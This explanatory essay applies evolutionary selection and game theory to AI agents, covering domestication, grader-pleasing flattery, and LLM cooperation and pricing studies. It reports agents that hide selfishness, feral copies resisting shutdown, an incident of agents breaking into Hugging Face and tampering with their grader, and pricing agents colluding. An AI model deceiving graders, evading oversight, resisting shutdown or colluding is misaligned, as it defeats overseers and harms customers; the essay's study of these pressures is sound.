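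The best-documented case is an experiment with silver foxes in Siberia. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes from fur farms, choosing the parents by how they behaved towards people. Lyudmila Trut, who later led the project, reported in 1999 that the team had bred about 45,000 foxes in 40 years. In later years, it typically let no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed. Foxes that sought out people, whimpering for attention and licking them as dogs do, went into an "elite" class. This class made up 18 per cent of the pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent by the time of Trut's report. The team didn't train the foxes, so the change was presumably inherited. It bred a separate line for hostility to people, and those foxes became more aggressive.

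The experiment also became famous for the claim that selection for tameness alone had produced floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in 2019. They traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had been breeding them since the late nineteenth century, and found that some of these traits were older than the experiment. Belyaev therefore started with farm-bred foxes rather than wild ones, and the ears and coats are poor evidence of what selection for tameness does. The criticism largely doesn't affect the evidence that the foxes' behaviour changed, which is the result that matters for AI.

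Hendrycks anticipated the objection that people breed AI systems as they breed dogs. He argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection matters little, because competitive pressure forces a company to choose whatever keeps it in business. That pressure is real, but competition between breeders is different from competition between animals. Dairy farmers compete hard on price, which has led them to breed cows that give a lot of milk but has not made the cows aggressive towards them. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which compete partly on safety because passengers avoid a company with a bad record. Flying has become much safer, with help from regulators and a better understanding of physics.

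Aviation shows that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, but Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate. A general-purpose system can fail in many more ways than an aircraft, and engineers understand it less well. Hendrycks adds that competition has already pushed developers from programs whose rules anyone could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to largely opaque neural networks. This is good evidence that buyers have cared more about performance than transparency, but not that they prefer selfish systems.

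### Edited copies

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that AI systems evolve the way wild animals do. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposed that natural selection comes in degrees. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, including how faithfully individuals reproduce their traits, how much success depends on those traits rather than luck, and whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success. Typical Darwinian populations vary a lot, pass on their traits accurately and improve by small steps. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they multiply but don't mutate.

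AI development is a marginal case for other reasons. Engineers design most of the variation with some idea of what each change will do, and they may replace a large part of a system at once. Companies also borrow freely from one another, so a model can inherit features from many lineages, whereas an animal inherits from its parents (though bacteria also swap genes across lineages). Boudry and Friederich also consider whether the selection itself is blind or guided by somebody's purposes, and they give this the most weight.

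In the Price equation, the engineers' changes belong in the second term. Suppose developers find and correct the looser rule in one out of ten copies of the agents that follow it, which leave 1.2 copies each. The second term is then −0.06 / 1.1 = −0.055, which outweighs the 0.045 from selection. The looser rule's share falls from 50 to 49.1 per cent, even though market selection still favours it. At that rate of correction, the share eventually settles at 40 per cent. To eliminate the rule, developers would have to recognise the fault and correct more than one copy in six. Borrowing between companies doesn't clearly help, since a profitable fault can spread that way as easily as a safety feature.

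All of this depends on people controlling which systems get copied. Biologists commonly distinguish domestic animals from wild ones by whether people control their reproduction, and by that standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could "go feral" if they began to copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and if the copies varied. Such systems would compete for computing time and money, and the ones that resisted being switched off would tend to remain. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave, and add that very intelligent systems might plan their own successors, in which case selection would no longer be blind. That is a fair point about Darwinism, but it offers people little comfort, because the systems might plan for purposes that people don't share.

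*Evolvable AI* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes much the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. The disagreement is mostly about how long people will keep that control. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that AI systems will do more and more of the design of their successors, while people decide, "at least initially", which systems receive computing resources. People's control could gradually weaken if they came to approve whatever an AI system recommended.

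### Selecting for charm, victory and appearances

A breeder in full control may still select for traits other than docility. Sales departments want persuasive systems, and armies want systems that win. Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI weapon bred to be lethal would be domesticated in their sense, but warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Hendrycks describes how TikTok's rivals copied its addictive short clips, and suggests that users will grow attached to charming AI companions and object when someone wants to delete them. He also imagines two agents, one easy to deactivate and the other so embedded in a company's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance. The second is likely to last longer, even if nobody chose it for that reason. His arguments are plausible, but he doesn't measure how strong any of these pressures is.

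Selecting for a trait that seems harmless, such as egg production, can produce aggression. A breeder who keeps several hens in a cage and breeds from the best individual layers may be choosing birds that do well by bullying the others. In 1996 the geneticist William Muir reported selecting whole cages of related hens by their combined results, which doesn't reward a hen for doing better at her neighbour's expense. Yearly mortality fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent within two generations, and eggs per hen rose. A company that ranks its AI agents against one another and copies the top performer might similarly select agents that succeed at the others' expense.

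Selection can also favour the appearance of a good trait over the trait itself. A fox does not know why an experimenter is reaching into its cage, but a capable AI agent might work out what its developers are looking for. Boudry and Friederich consider an agent that hides its selfishness to be selected. They object that this argument is nearly circular, because the agent must already be selfish before selection can favour its disguise. They add that the deception would count as Darwinian only if it also built up over many generations without provoking an effective response from the designers.

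Their objection works against a scheming agent, but selection can favour appearances without one. Suppose a person grades answers to 100 questions and is mistaken about ten of them. A model that gives the true answers scores 90, and a model that gives the answers the grader believes scores 100. If the developer keeps the higher scorer, flattery spreads, even though neither model wanted anything and nobody selected for dishonesty. Hendrycks also describes this pressure. It could build up over many generations, because the developer would see only rising scores. The remedy is to check answers against something flattery can't influence, such as whether a program runs, but many questions have no such check.

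### Copies that succeed or fail together

Users and developers usually want an agent to finish its task and follow rules, but these demands sometimes conflict. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what selection does in that case. The unit in the model is a lineage, meaning all the copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy faces the same choice between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to choose between sending a document and withholding it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action leave m copies each, and the others leave none.

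Suppose a share f of the lineage does the task, and the environment rewards the task with probability p. The lineage then grows by a factor of mf when the task pays and m(1 − f) when obeying the rule pays. Because these factors multiply over time, the long-run growth rate is the average of their logarithms:

G(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

A lineage grows fastest when p / f = (1 − p) / (1 − f), which means f = p. It then takes each action exactly as often as the environment rewards it.

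In the paper's main example, doing the task is rewarded in 80 per cent of generations. The table shows lineages that start with 1,000 copies, with m = 2, over ten generations in which doing the task is rewarded eight times and obeying the rule twice.

| Share of copies doing the task | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 68% | About 6,900 |
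| 95% | 77% | About 1,700 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but a lineage in which every copy does so dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. Splitting the copies between the task and the rule reduces this risk, much as spreading money over several investments does. No copy needs to know this or care about the lineage, because selection leaves more of the lineages that happen to divide well.

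In the model, whether selection favours selfishness or docility depends on p. If an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is done, p is 1 and the winning lineage completes its tasks even when that means breaking rules. If people never reward completing the task in a certain situation, p is 0 and the winning lineage always obeys the rule there.

Brennan and colleagues also ask how long good conduct lasts once the selector changes. They consider an agent that does the task as often as its experience suggests the task will be rewarded. The agent first meets a situation 100 times with people who always reward following the rule, then moves to a test environment that rewards only doing the task. It takes another 100 encounters before at least half of the agent's copies break the rule, but an inspector who checks one random copy at each encounter will probably have seen a violation by the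 twelfth. With 1,000 training encounters, these figures rise to 1,000 and 37. If an agent instead shifts its behaviour a tenth of the way towards each new result, at least half of its copies break the rule within seven encounters, however long the training was.

The 80/20 result depends heavily on the assumption that all copies succeed or fail together. If each copy serves its own customer, and the customers judge independently, the fastest-growing lineage always does the task. If all copies have the same outcome half the time, the best share is about 88 per cent. The result also depends on the penalties. If rule-breakers keep a tenth of their copies instead of none, the best share rises from 80 to about 89 per cent. If instead agents that refuse the task keep half their copies when doing it is rewarded, always obeying the rule is best whenever the task is rewarded no more than half the time.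 The agents in the model also can't ask for clarification, which is often sensible.

The model does not describe ordinary reinforcement learning either. When Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks to repeat their own rewarded actions, the networks moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often. Networks that instead predicted which action would be rewarded, and kept training on their whole history, came close to matching the reward frequencies. Nobody has yet tested the model's predictions on a language model.

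A more serious omission is that agents in the model can't influence the grader. Brennan and colleagues begin their paper with an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks in separate computing environments. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues don't claim that selection caused this behaviour. But an agent that can change its own grade can change p, which the model treats as fixed from outside.

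### Who selects, and on what

A forecast of whether AI systems will become competitive or docile therefore has to start with who decides which systems get copied, and on what basis. The animal cases in the table are results, while the AI cases are predictions that developers could check.

| Population | Who controls copying | What earns copies | Trait that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belyaev's foxes | Breeders | Friendliness to people | Tameness |
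| Fighting dogs | Breeders | Winning fights | Aggression |
| Office agents whose customers check the work and can sue | Developers, guided by customers | Correct work within the rules | Reliability |
| AI companions | Developers, guided by users | Time that users spend | Charm, and making it hard to leave |
| Agents that an automatic scorer grades | Developers | Tasks that look finished | Rule-breaking where the scorer doesn't check |
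| Programs that copy themselves | Nobody | Getting hold of computing time | Self-preservation and competition |

These predictions could also change depending on whether an agent gains when another loses, as a hen does if the breeder counts only her own eggs, and on how severe the consequences are when someone discovers a violation. A company that withdraws every copy of a model after a serious breach selects much more strongly for good conduct than one that apologises and keeps selling it. A company's records of which models it kept, which it withdrew and why are better evidence of how their successors will behave than the fact that AI systems compete.

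## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and cooperation between unrelated agents

Two agents working for rival companies can often both gain by helping each other, though each would gain more by taking the help and giving none. Unrelated animals face the same conflict, and game theorists study it with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms' research agents agree to swap data, and each can send a good file (cooperate) or a useless one (defect). They choose at the same time, and the table gives an agent's score for each pair of choices.

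| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 5 | 1 |

An agent scores more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. But two agents that both defect get 1 point each, when they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. If they meet only once, mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

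The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that helping unrelated animals can spread by natural selection if they return the help later. He called this reciprocal altruism. It requires animals to meet repeatedly, recognise one another and do better when both help than when neither does. Vampire bats are a well-known example. A bat that has failed to feed may get regurgitated blood from its roost-mates, who give more readily to bats that have fed them before.

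Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. The winner, tit for tat, was among the simplest. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second, larger tournament, and tit for tat won again. It can never outscore its opponent within a match, but it won on total points because it cooperated with programs that cooperated in return and lost little to the rest.

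### The two-thirds threshold

Whether tit for tat pays depends on w, the chance that another round follows. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, so each can expect

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w).

An invader who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w / (1 − w) in total. This is no better than cooperating if

3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w), or w ≥ 1/2.

A subtler invader defects and cooperates in turn. It gets 5, then 0, then 5 again, for a total of 5 / (1 − w²), which is no better than cooperating if

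3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 / (1 − w²), or w ≥ 2/3.

Tit for tat reacts only to its opponent's last move, so the best reply to it is to cooperate every round, defect every round, or alternate between the two. No other invader needs checking, so with these payoffs tit for tat resists invasion if the chance of another round is at least two thirds.

| Chance of another round | Always cooperates | Always defects | Alternates |
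|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| 75% | 12 | 8 | 11.4 |
| 25% | 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

If the chance of another round, w, is below one half, even a player who punishes a single defection for the rest of the match can't make cooperation worthwhile for its opponent. But a high w doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a population of constant defectors is stable too. With w at 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors expects 9 points per match, while the defectors get 10 from one another. Tit-for-tat players start to do better than the defectors when about one in 20 of their matches is against another tit-for-tat player.

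The derivation holds whatever the points stand for. If they are surviving young, it describes which genes spread, and a bat that shares blood needn't expect anything in return. If they are something an agent wants, it describes which action a far-sighted agent would choose. Cooperation alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent represents the future. A sudden change in w is more informative, because an agent that looks ahead can adjust as soon as it is told the new value, while an agent following an inherited or trained rule will behave as before until selection or training changes the rule.

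### Seven tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, made such changes in seven tournaments with the payoffs above. Matches had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, and never went beyond 30 rounds. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten hand-written programs and two language models. Before every move, a model received the payoffs, the chance of the match ending, the moves so far and an instruction to maximise its total score. It wrote out its reasons and then chose a move. After every player had played every other, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. Each tournament had five such phases, and the models made almost 32,000 decisions in all.

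The older models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and dropped most of the hand-written programs. The table shows how often each developer's model cooperated.

| Tournament | Chance of another round | Above two thirds? | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
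| Older models | 90% | Yes | 63.1% | 80.9% | |
| Older models | 75% | Yes | 47.3% | 80.2% | |
| Newer models | 90% | Yes | 85.2% | 87.6% | |
| Newer models | 75% | Yes | 76.8% | 87.1% | |
| Newer models | 25% | No | 2.2% | 95.7% | |
| Newer models, with a random player added in each phase | 90% | Yes | 84.4% | 87.3% | |
| Three developers' models | 90% | Yes | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

Above the threshold, the newer models cooperated most of the time. Below it, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected, as the theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than it had in longer matches. GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places, and the other eight went to a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting.

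The threshold isn't an exact forecast for these tournaments, because some opponents moved at random or alternated, and defecting against those makes sense at any match length. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once. They describe a 25 per cent chance of ending as a sweet spot for stability, since the population in the newer models' tournament at that setting never changed. Rounding may explain part of this, because a strategy with two copies kept two unless its score differed from the average by at least about 12 per cent.

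The developers' models differed most in how they responded to being exploited. In the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 62.6 per cent of the time immediately after being exploited, GPT-4o mini 47.3 per cent and Gemini 9.1 per cent. Each model began with four of the 20 places. Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three, so forgiveness did not hurt Claude's results much.

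The models' written reasons fit their moves. In a sample from the tournament with the shortest matches, 146 of Gemini's 148 explanations referred to the likely end of the match, as did three of GPT-4o mini's ten. In one of those three, GPT-4o mini cooperated despite citing the 75 per cent chance that the match would end, to build trust in case it continued. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning drove the decisions. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it, since a model could choose a move first and then write a reason to match.

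People also respond to the chance of another round. The economist Pedro Dal Bó reported in 2005 that volunteers cooperated more when a repeated dilemma was more likely to continue. Direct comparisons with language models are scarce. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, whereas Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had small models play invented characters against GPT-4.1 mini in a game called "Split or Steal", with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both sides split in about 74 per cent of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 per cent. Characters described as analytical were the most likely to exploit their partner, so a short character description can change how a model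 plays.

### Strategies that models wrote in advance

For a different kind of tournament, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models to write complete strategies for the repeated dilemma: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedure followed one that Willis and colleagues had used on earlier models. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language, then turned them into programs. This gave 12 combinations of model and prompt.

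For each combination, a simulated population started with four agents of each attitude. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied, each copy replaced another agent, and the process continued until only one attitude remained. Over 500 runs, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. Aggressive agents won between 2 and 27 per cent of runs, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

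The game itself accounts for much of what Zúñiga Bolívar calls a cooperative bias. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, so a player who provoked retaliation scored less over many rounds. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies averaged about 1.1 points a round against its cooperative strategies, while the cooperative strategies averaged 3 against each other. The models can evidently write strategies that cooperate and retaliate. Since the prompt assigned the attitude, the result doesn't show which attitude a model would adopt without being assigned one.

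Mistakes made cooperation more fragile. When the simulation reversed 10 per cent of moves at random, aggressive agents won more often in all 12 combinations. When moves could be reversed and eight of the 12 agents were aggressive from the start, aggressive agents won 52 to 77 per cent of runs. A known weakness of tit for tat is that one accidental defection starts a chain of retaliation that lasts until another accident. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes spend equal time in each of the game's four outcomes, so each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points a round instead of 3.

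The highest figure, 77 per cent, was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the lowest was for GPT-5.4 Mini. Zúñiga Bolívar found that the outcome correlated most strongly with the developer, but warned against treating the developer as the cause. Each developer's model also wrote the program code, so a difference in coding skill could look like a difference in attitude. Results also differed between Google's two models. With the plainest prompt, balanced numbers and no mistakes, aggressive agents won 14 per cent of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only about 2 per cent for each of the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

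A second study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), removed the problem with coding by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for strategies from four Chinese laboratories' models. Aggressive agents won 1 per cent of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 in between. Four of the six differences between pairs of laboratories were statistically significant. The average was 5.0 per cent, the same as for the Western models, so a model's laboratory helps to predict the outcome but its country does not.

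The cooperative attitude won most often in 6 of 12 combinations for the Chinese models. *Not a Monolith* reports 9 of 12 for the Western models, one fewer than the earlier paper reported, and finds that the gap between the Chinese and Western models could be due to chance. Many of these contests were near-ties between the cooperative and neutral attitudes. When a different model wrote the code for a sample of the strategies, the Chinese models' count rose from 6 to 9.

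### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A cooperative agent might be responding to what cooperation achieves, or it might cooperate regardless. Huynh, Pham and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), using a game originally designed to study climate negotiations. The game lasts ten rounds. Each of its six players starts with 40 units and can pay nothing, 2 units or 4 units per round towards a common pool. Players keep whatever they have left if the total reaches 120. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

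An equal split of the target costs each player 20 units and leaves 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40 × (1 − p). The two are equal when

40 × (1 − p) = 20, or p = 1/2.

Groups that care only about average payoffs should therefore contribute nothing when the risk is below a half, and just enough to reach the target when the risk is above a half. Contributing nothing is still an equilibrium even at high risk, much as constant defection is in the repeated dilemma.

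Groups of six copies of one model played at 11 levels of risk. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed close to 20 units per player at every risk above zero, and Grok 4.20 contributed far more than was needed. People were much more sensitive to risk. In the original human experiment, half of the groups reached the target at 90 per cent risk and none did at 10 per cent, whereas the Gemini groups reached it every time.

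Fear of losing everything could explain contributing when the risk is low, but not when it is zero, because a contribution then protects nothing. The zero-risk condition resembles the contingency degradation test for rats, in which an action stops producing its usual benefit. Only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing. The other models may have been following a habit-like rule, or they may have taken reaching the target as their goal, since they were told that the group "must" reach it but not what the player wanted. Huynh and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt.

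| Average contribution at zero risk | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, own payoff is all that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Neutral wording changed contributions little, but stating a goal changed them a great deal for three of the models, so the original behaviour wasn't a fixed habit. Even with that goal, Claude and Gemini contributed about 20 units at both 10 and 90 per cent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a small contribution at the lower risk (7.7) to a full share at the higher one (20.1).

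The models were better at identifying the more profitable plan than at following it. When asked separately which plan would pay more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer for each level of risk, but they then contributed as before.

The models did react to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues grouped a model with five programmed partners who each always gave the same amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what four of the models contributed. The level of risk, together with its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 per cent. But Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the target had become impossible to reach or the pool had already reached it. No belief about the partners can justify those contributions, though an arithmetic mistake might explain some of them, because the prompt didn't show the running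 total.

When each player gives only an equal share, the group also misses its target if one player stops early. Qwen often gave nothing in the last round, and groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen player still earned more than the others in its group. When Huynh and colleagues simulated players copying higher earners within a single group, selection favoured Qwen, as it favoured bullying hens in a shared cage.

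### Do better reasoners contribute less?

Gemini's success in short matches might suggest that models will cooperate less as they get better at working out their own advantage. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reported evidence for this from a public-goods game. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent, and its members share it equally. If all seven belong to the same pool, each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 1.6 / 7 = 0.23 to the agent who gave it. A self-interested agent should therefore give nothing, although each agent would get 32 tokens if all gave everything.

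Agents also chose in each round whether to join a pool whose members could reward or punish one another. Each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target. The prompt described the rules without giving the agents any goal.

| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People, in the experiment on which the game was based | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 |
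| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The five entries at the bottom of the table are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Each contributed less than every ordinary model, and o1-mini gave at most a quarter of its tokens 69 per cent of the time. Reasoning may not be the cause, because o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort and the models differ in many ways besides reasoning. The models also all date from 2024 or early 2025.

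People and language models sustained cooperation in different ways. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while GPT-4o never punished and Llama punished about once for every 17 rewards. Llama's contributions therefore stayed high with little punishment, but a group that rarely punishes might be vulnerable to a newcomer that takes without giving. The experiment didn't test this because each group consisted of copies of one model.

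### Pricing agents

Cooperation between players can be bad for everyone else. In the story that gave the dilemma its name, two prisoners cooperate by refusing to testify against each other, and the police would prefer them to defect. Similarly, competing firms can cooperate by keeping their prices high, and their customers would prefer them to defect by cutting prices.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent was told to maximise its firm's long-run profit. It saw past prices and its own sales, and kept notes for itself. It could communicate with its rival only through prices, didn't know that the rival was a machine, and wasn't told to collude.

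The demand formula in the experiment makes this market a prisoner's dilemma. Each unit costs 1 to supply. Firms that compete fully would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. If each firm has to choose between these two prices, the profits per period are:

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.92 | 34 | 12 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 37 | 22 |

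A firm that undercuts its rival gains 3 once, but loses 12 in every later period if the rival then cuts its price too. High prices are therefore stable if the chance of another period is above 3 / (3 + 12) = 0.2, far below the two-thirds threshold of the original game. The firms in the experiment could choose any price, and a smaller cut is more profitable, which raises the threshold to about 0.4.

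The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, so customers paid more. They also responded to each other much as forgiving tit-for-tat players would. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the effect of the cut faded over several periods.

The wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose. One version repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The first led to substantially higher prices and to total profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given that version also wrote more often about avoiding price wars.

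Fish and colleagues then tested whether such thoughts influenced prices. They reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the simulation continue. The resulting prices were substantially higher. This is better evidence that written reasoning guides action than the correlations from the seven tournaments, because the experimenters changed the reasoning themselves.

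The results held when the two firms used different pricing agents, and with the much newer GPT-5.2. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that chose how much of several goods to produce, rather than what to charge, also avoided competing by dividing the market between them. It is harder to know how much this happens in real markets. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Adams and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, but such firms may differ from the rest in other ways.

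### Payoffs, names and training

In 2004 the psychologist Varda Liberman and colleagues reported that about two thirds of their volunteers cooperated at first in a dilemma called the Community Game, but only about a third did when the same game was called the Wall Street Game. A model that plays for points should play the same way whatever the game is called.

Language models are also sensitive to how a game is described. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) used published results for three models and four games to recalculate the effect, and estimated that, with the same payoffs, a story about sharing with friends raised cooperation by 31 percentage points over a story about business. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) contains a pair of prompts that would isolate the effect of the description in the repeated dilemma. Both use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but one calls the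 moves "cooperate" and "defect" while the other offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting someone for personal gain.

Recognising the game can also affect how language models play, since their training data presumably includes a great deal about Axelrod's work. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) withholds the game's name and asks models to choose between blue and yellow. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to make recalling this material less useful by varying the chance of the game ending. This helps, but models could still recall the usual textbook advice to cooperate in long games and defect in short ones.

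The payoffs themselves also affect models' choices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave 14 models realistic stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma or of Chicken, in which the worst outcome occurs when neither side gives way. Adding numerical payoffs made equilibrium choices 7.7 percentage points more common and choices that were best for the group 10.6 points less common. When models saw only the payoffs, with no story, the vast majority chose the equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting.

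But models can also respond to payoffs in ways that game theory doesn't predict. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the two-thirds threshold, because the factor cancels out. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) proposes scaling payoffs as a test, and Huynh and colleagues cite evidence that models cooperate more in repeated dilemmas as the stakes rise. This may be because models treat large numbers as a sign that the matter is serious.

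When models behave differently under the same prompt and payoffs, training is the most likely reason. It could explain why GPT-4o mini kept cooperating in matches that usually ended after one round, and why several models contribute an equal share when given no goal. Huynh and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to do their part unless told otherwise, though their experiments can't confirm this.

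These results support attributing different goals to different models. The assumption that Gemini 2.5 Flash is trying to maximise its score predicts its switch from cooperation to defection, while no fixed rule about cooperating does. For GPT-4o mini, the rule "cooperate unless provoked" predicts its behaviour nearly as well as any goal. In the collective-risk game, the rule "pay an equal share" predicts Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's behaviour much better than the assumption that it wants to keep as much as possible.

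Game theory predicts a model's choices better than the developer's name does when the prompt shows the payoffs with little or no story and the game has a single equilibrium. In *GT-HarmBench*'s bare dilemmas, most models defected regardless of developer. But game theory failed to predict GPT-4o mini's choices in the shortest matches, even with a stated goal and a single equilibrium, so the model must also act on the numbers it is given.

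Above the threshold, theory permits anything from constant cooperation to constant defection, and the past behaviour of a developer's models can help narrow this down. It was most useful in the shortest matches, where the newer Google and OpenAI models cooperated 2 and 96 per cent of the time, respectively, compared with 85 and 88 per cent in the long matches. Even in short matches it is a rough guide, because Google's own models differ so much. A company that wants to know how its agent will treat a stranger would do better to test that exact model with the prompt it intends to use, varying the payoffs and the chance of another round but keeping the wording the same.

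## Relatives and copies, and cooperation between agents that share genes or goals

An agent may help a stranger because the two are likely to meet again, but a worker honeybee that dies defending her hive gets nothing in return. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how natural selection could favour such sacrifices. A gene that leads an animal to help its relatives can spread even if the helper is worse off, because some of those relatives carry copies of the same gene.

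Hamilton's rule says that selection favours helping when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that both inherited the same copy of a gene from a recent ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose an animal can give up one offspring so that a relative has three more. If the relative is a sibling, rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and selection favours helping. If it is a cousin, rb is only 0.375, and selection doesn't. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would lay down his life for "two brothers or eight first cousins", the numbers at which his genes would break even.

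An organism's inclusive fitness is its own reproductive success plus its effects on the reproductive success of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Natural selection shapes behavior by this criterion, but an animal can behave as inclusive fitness theory predicts without representing inclusive fitness. It often relies on a simple cue of kinship, such as a familiar smell or, for children raised on a kibbutz, having grown up together.

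### Bodies and hives

Nearly all the cells of a human body descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes. With r at 1, the rule becomes b > c, so a cell's genes gain from any sacrifice that helps the body more than it harms the cell. Skin cells die at the surface and white blood cells die fighting bacteria, while only eggs and sperm pass genes on to children. Cooperation can still fail if a mutation makes a cell divide faster than its neighbours and its descendants spread as a cancer. The immune system destroys many abnormal cells, so the body relies on policing as well as shared genes.

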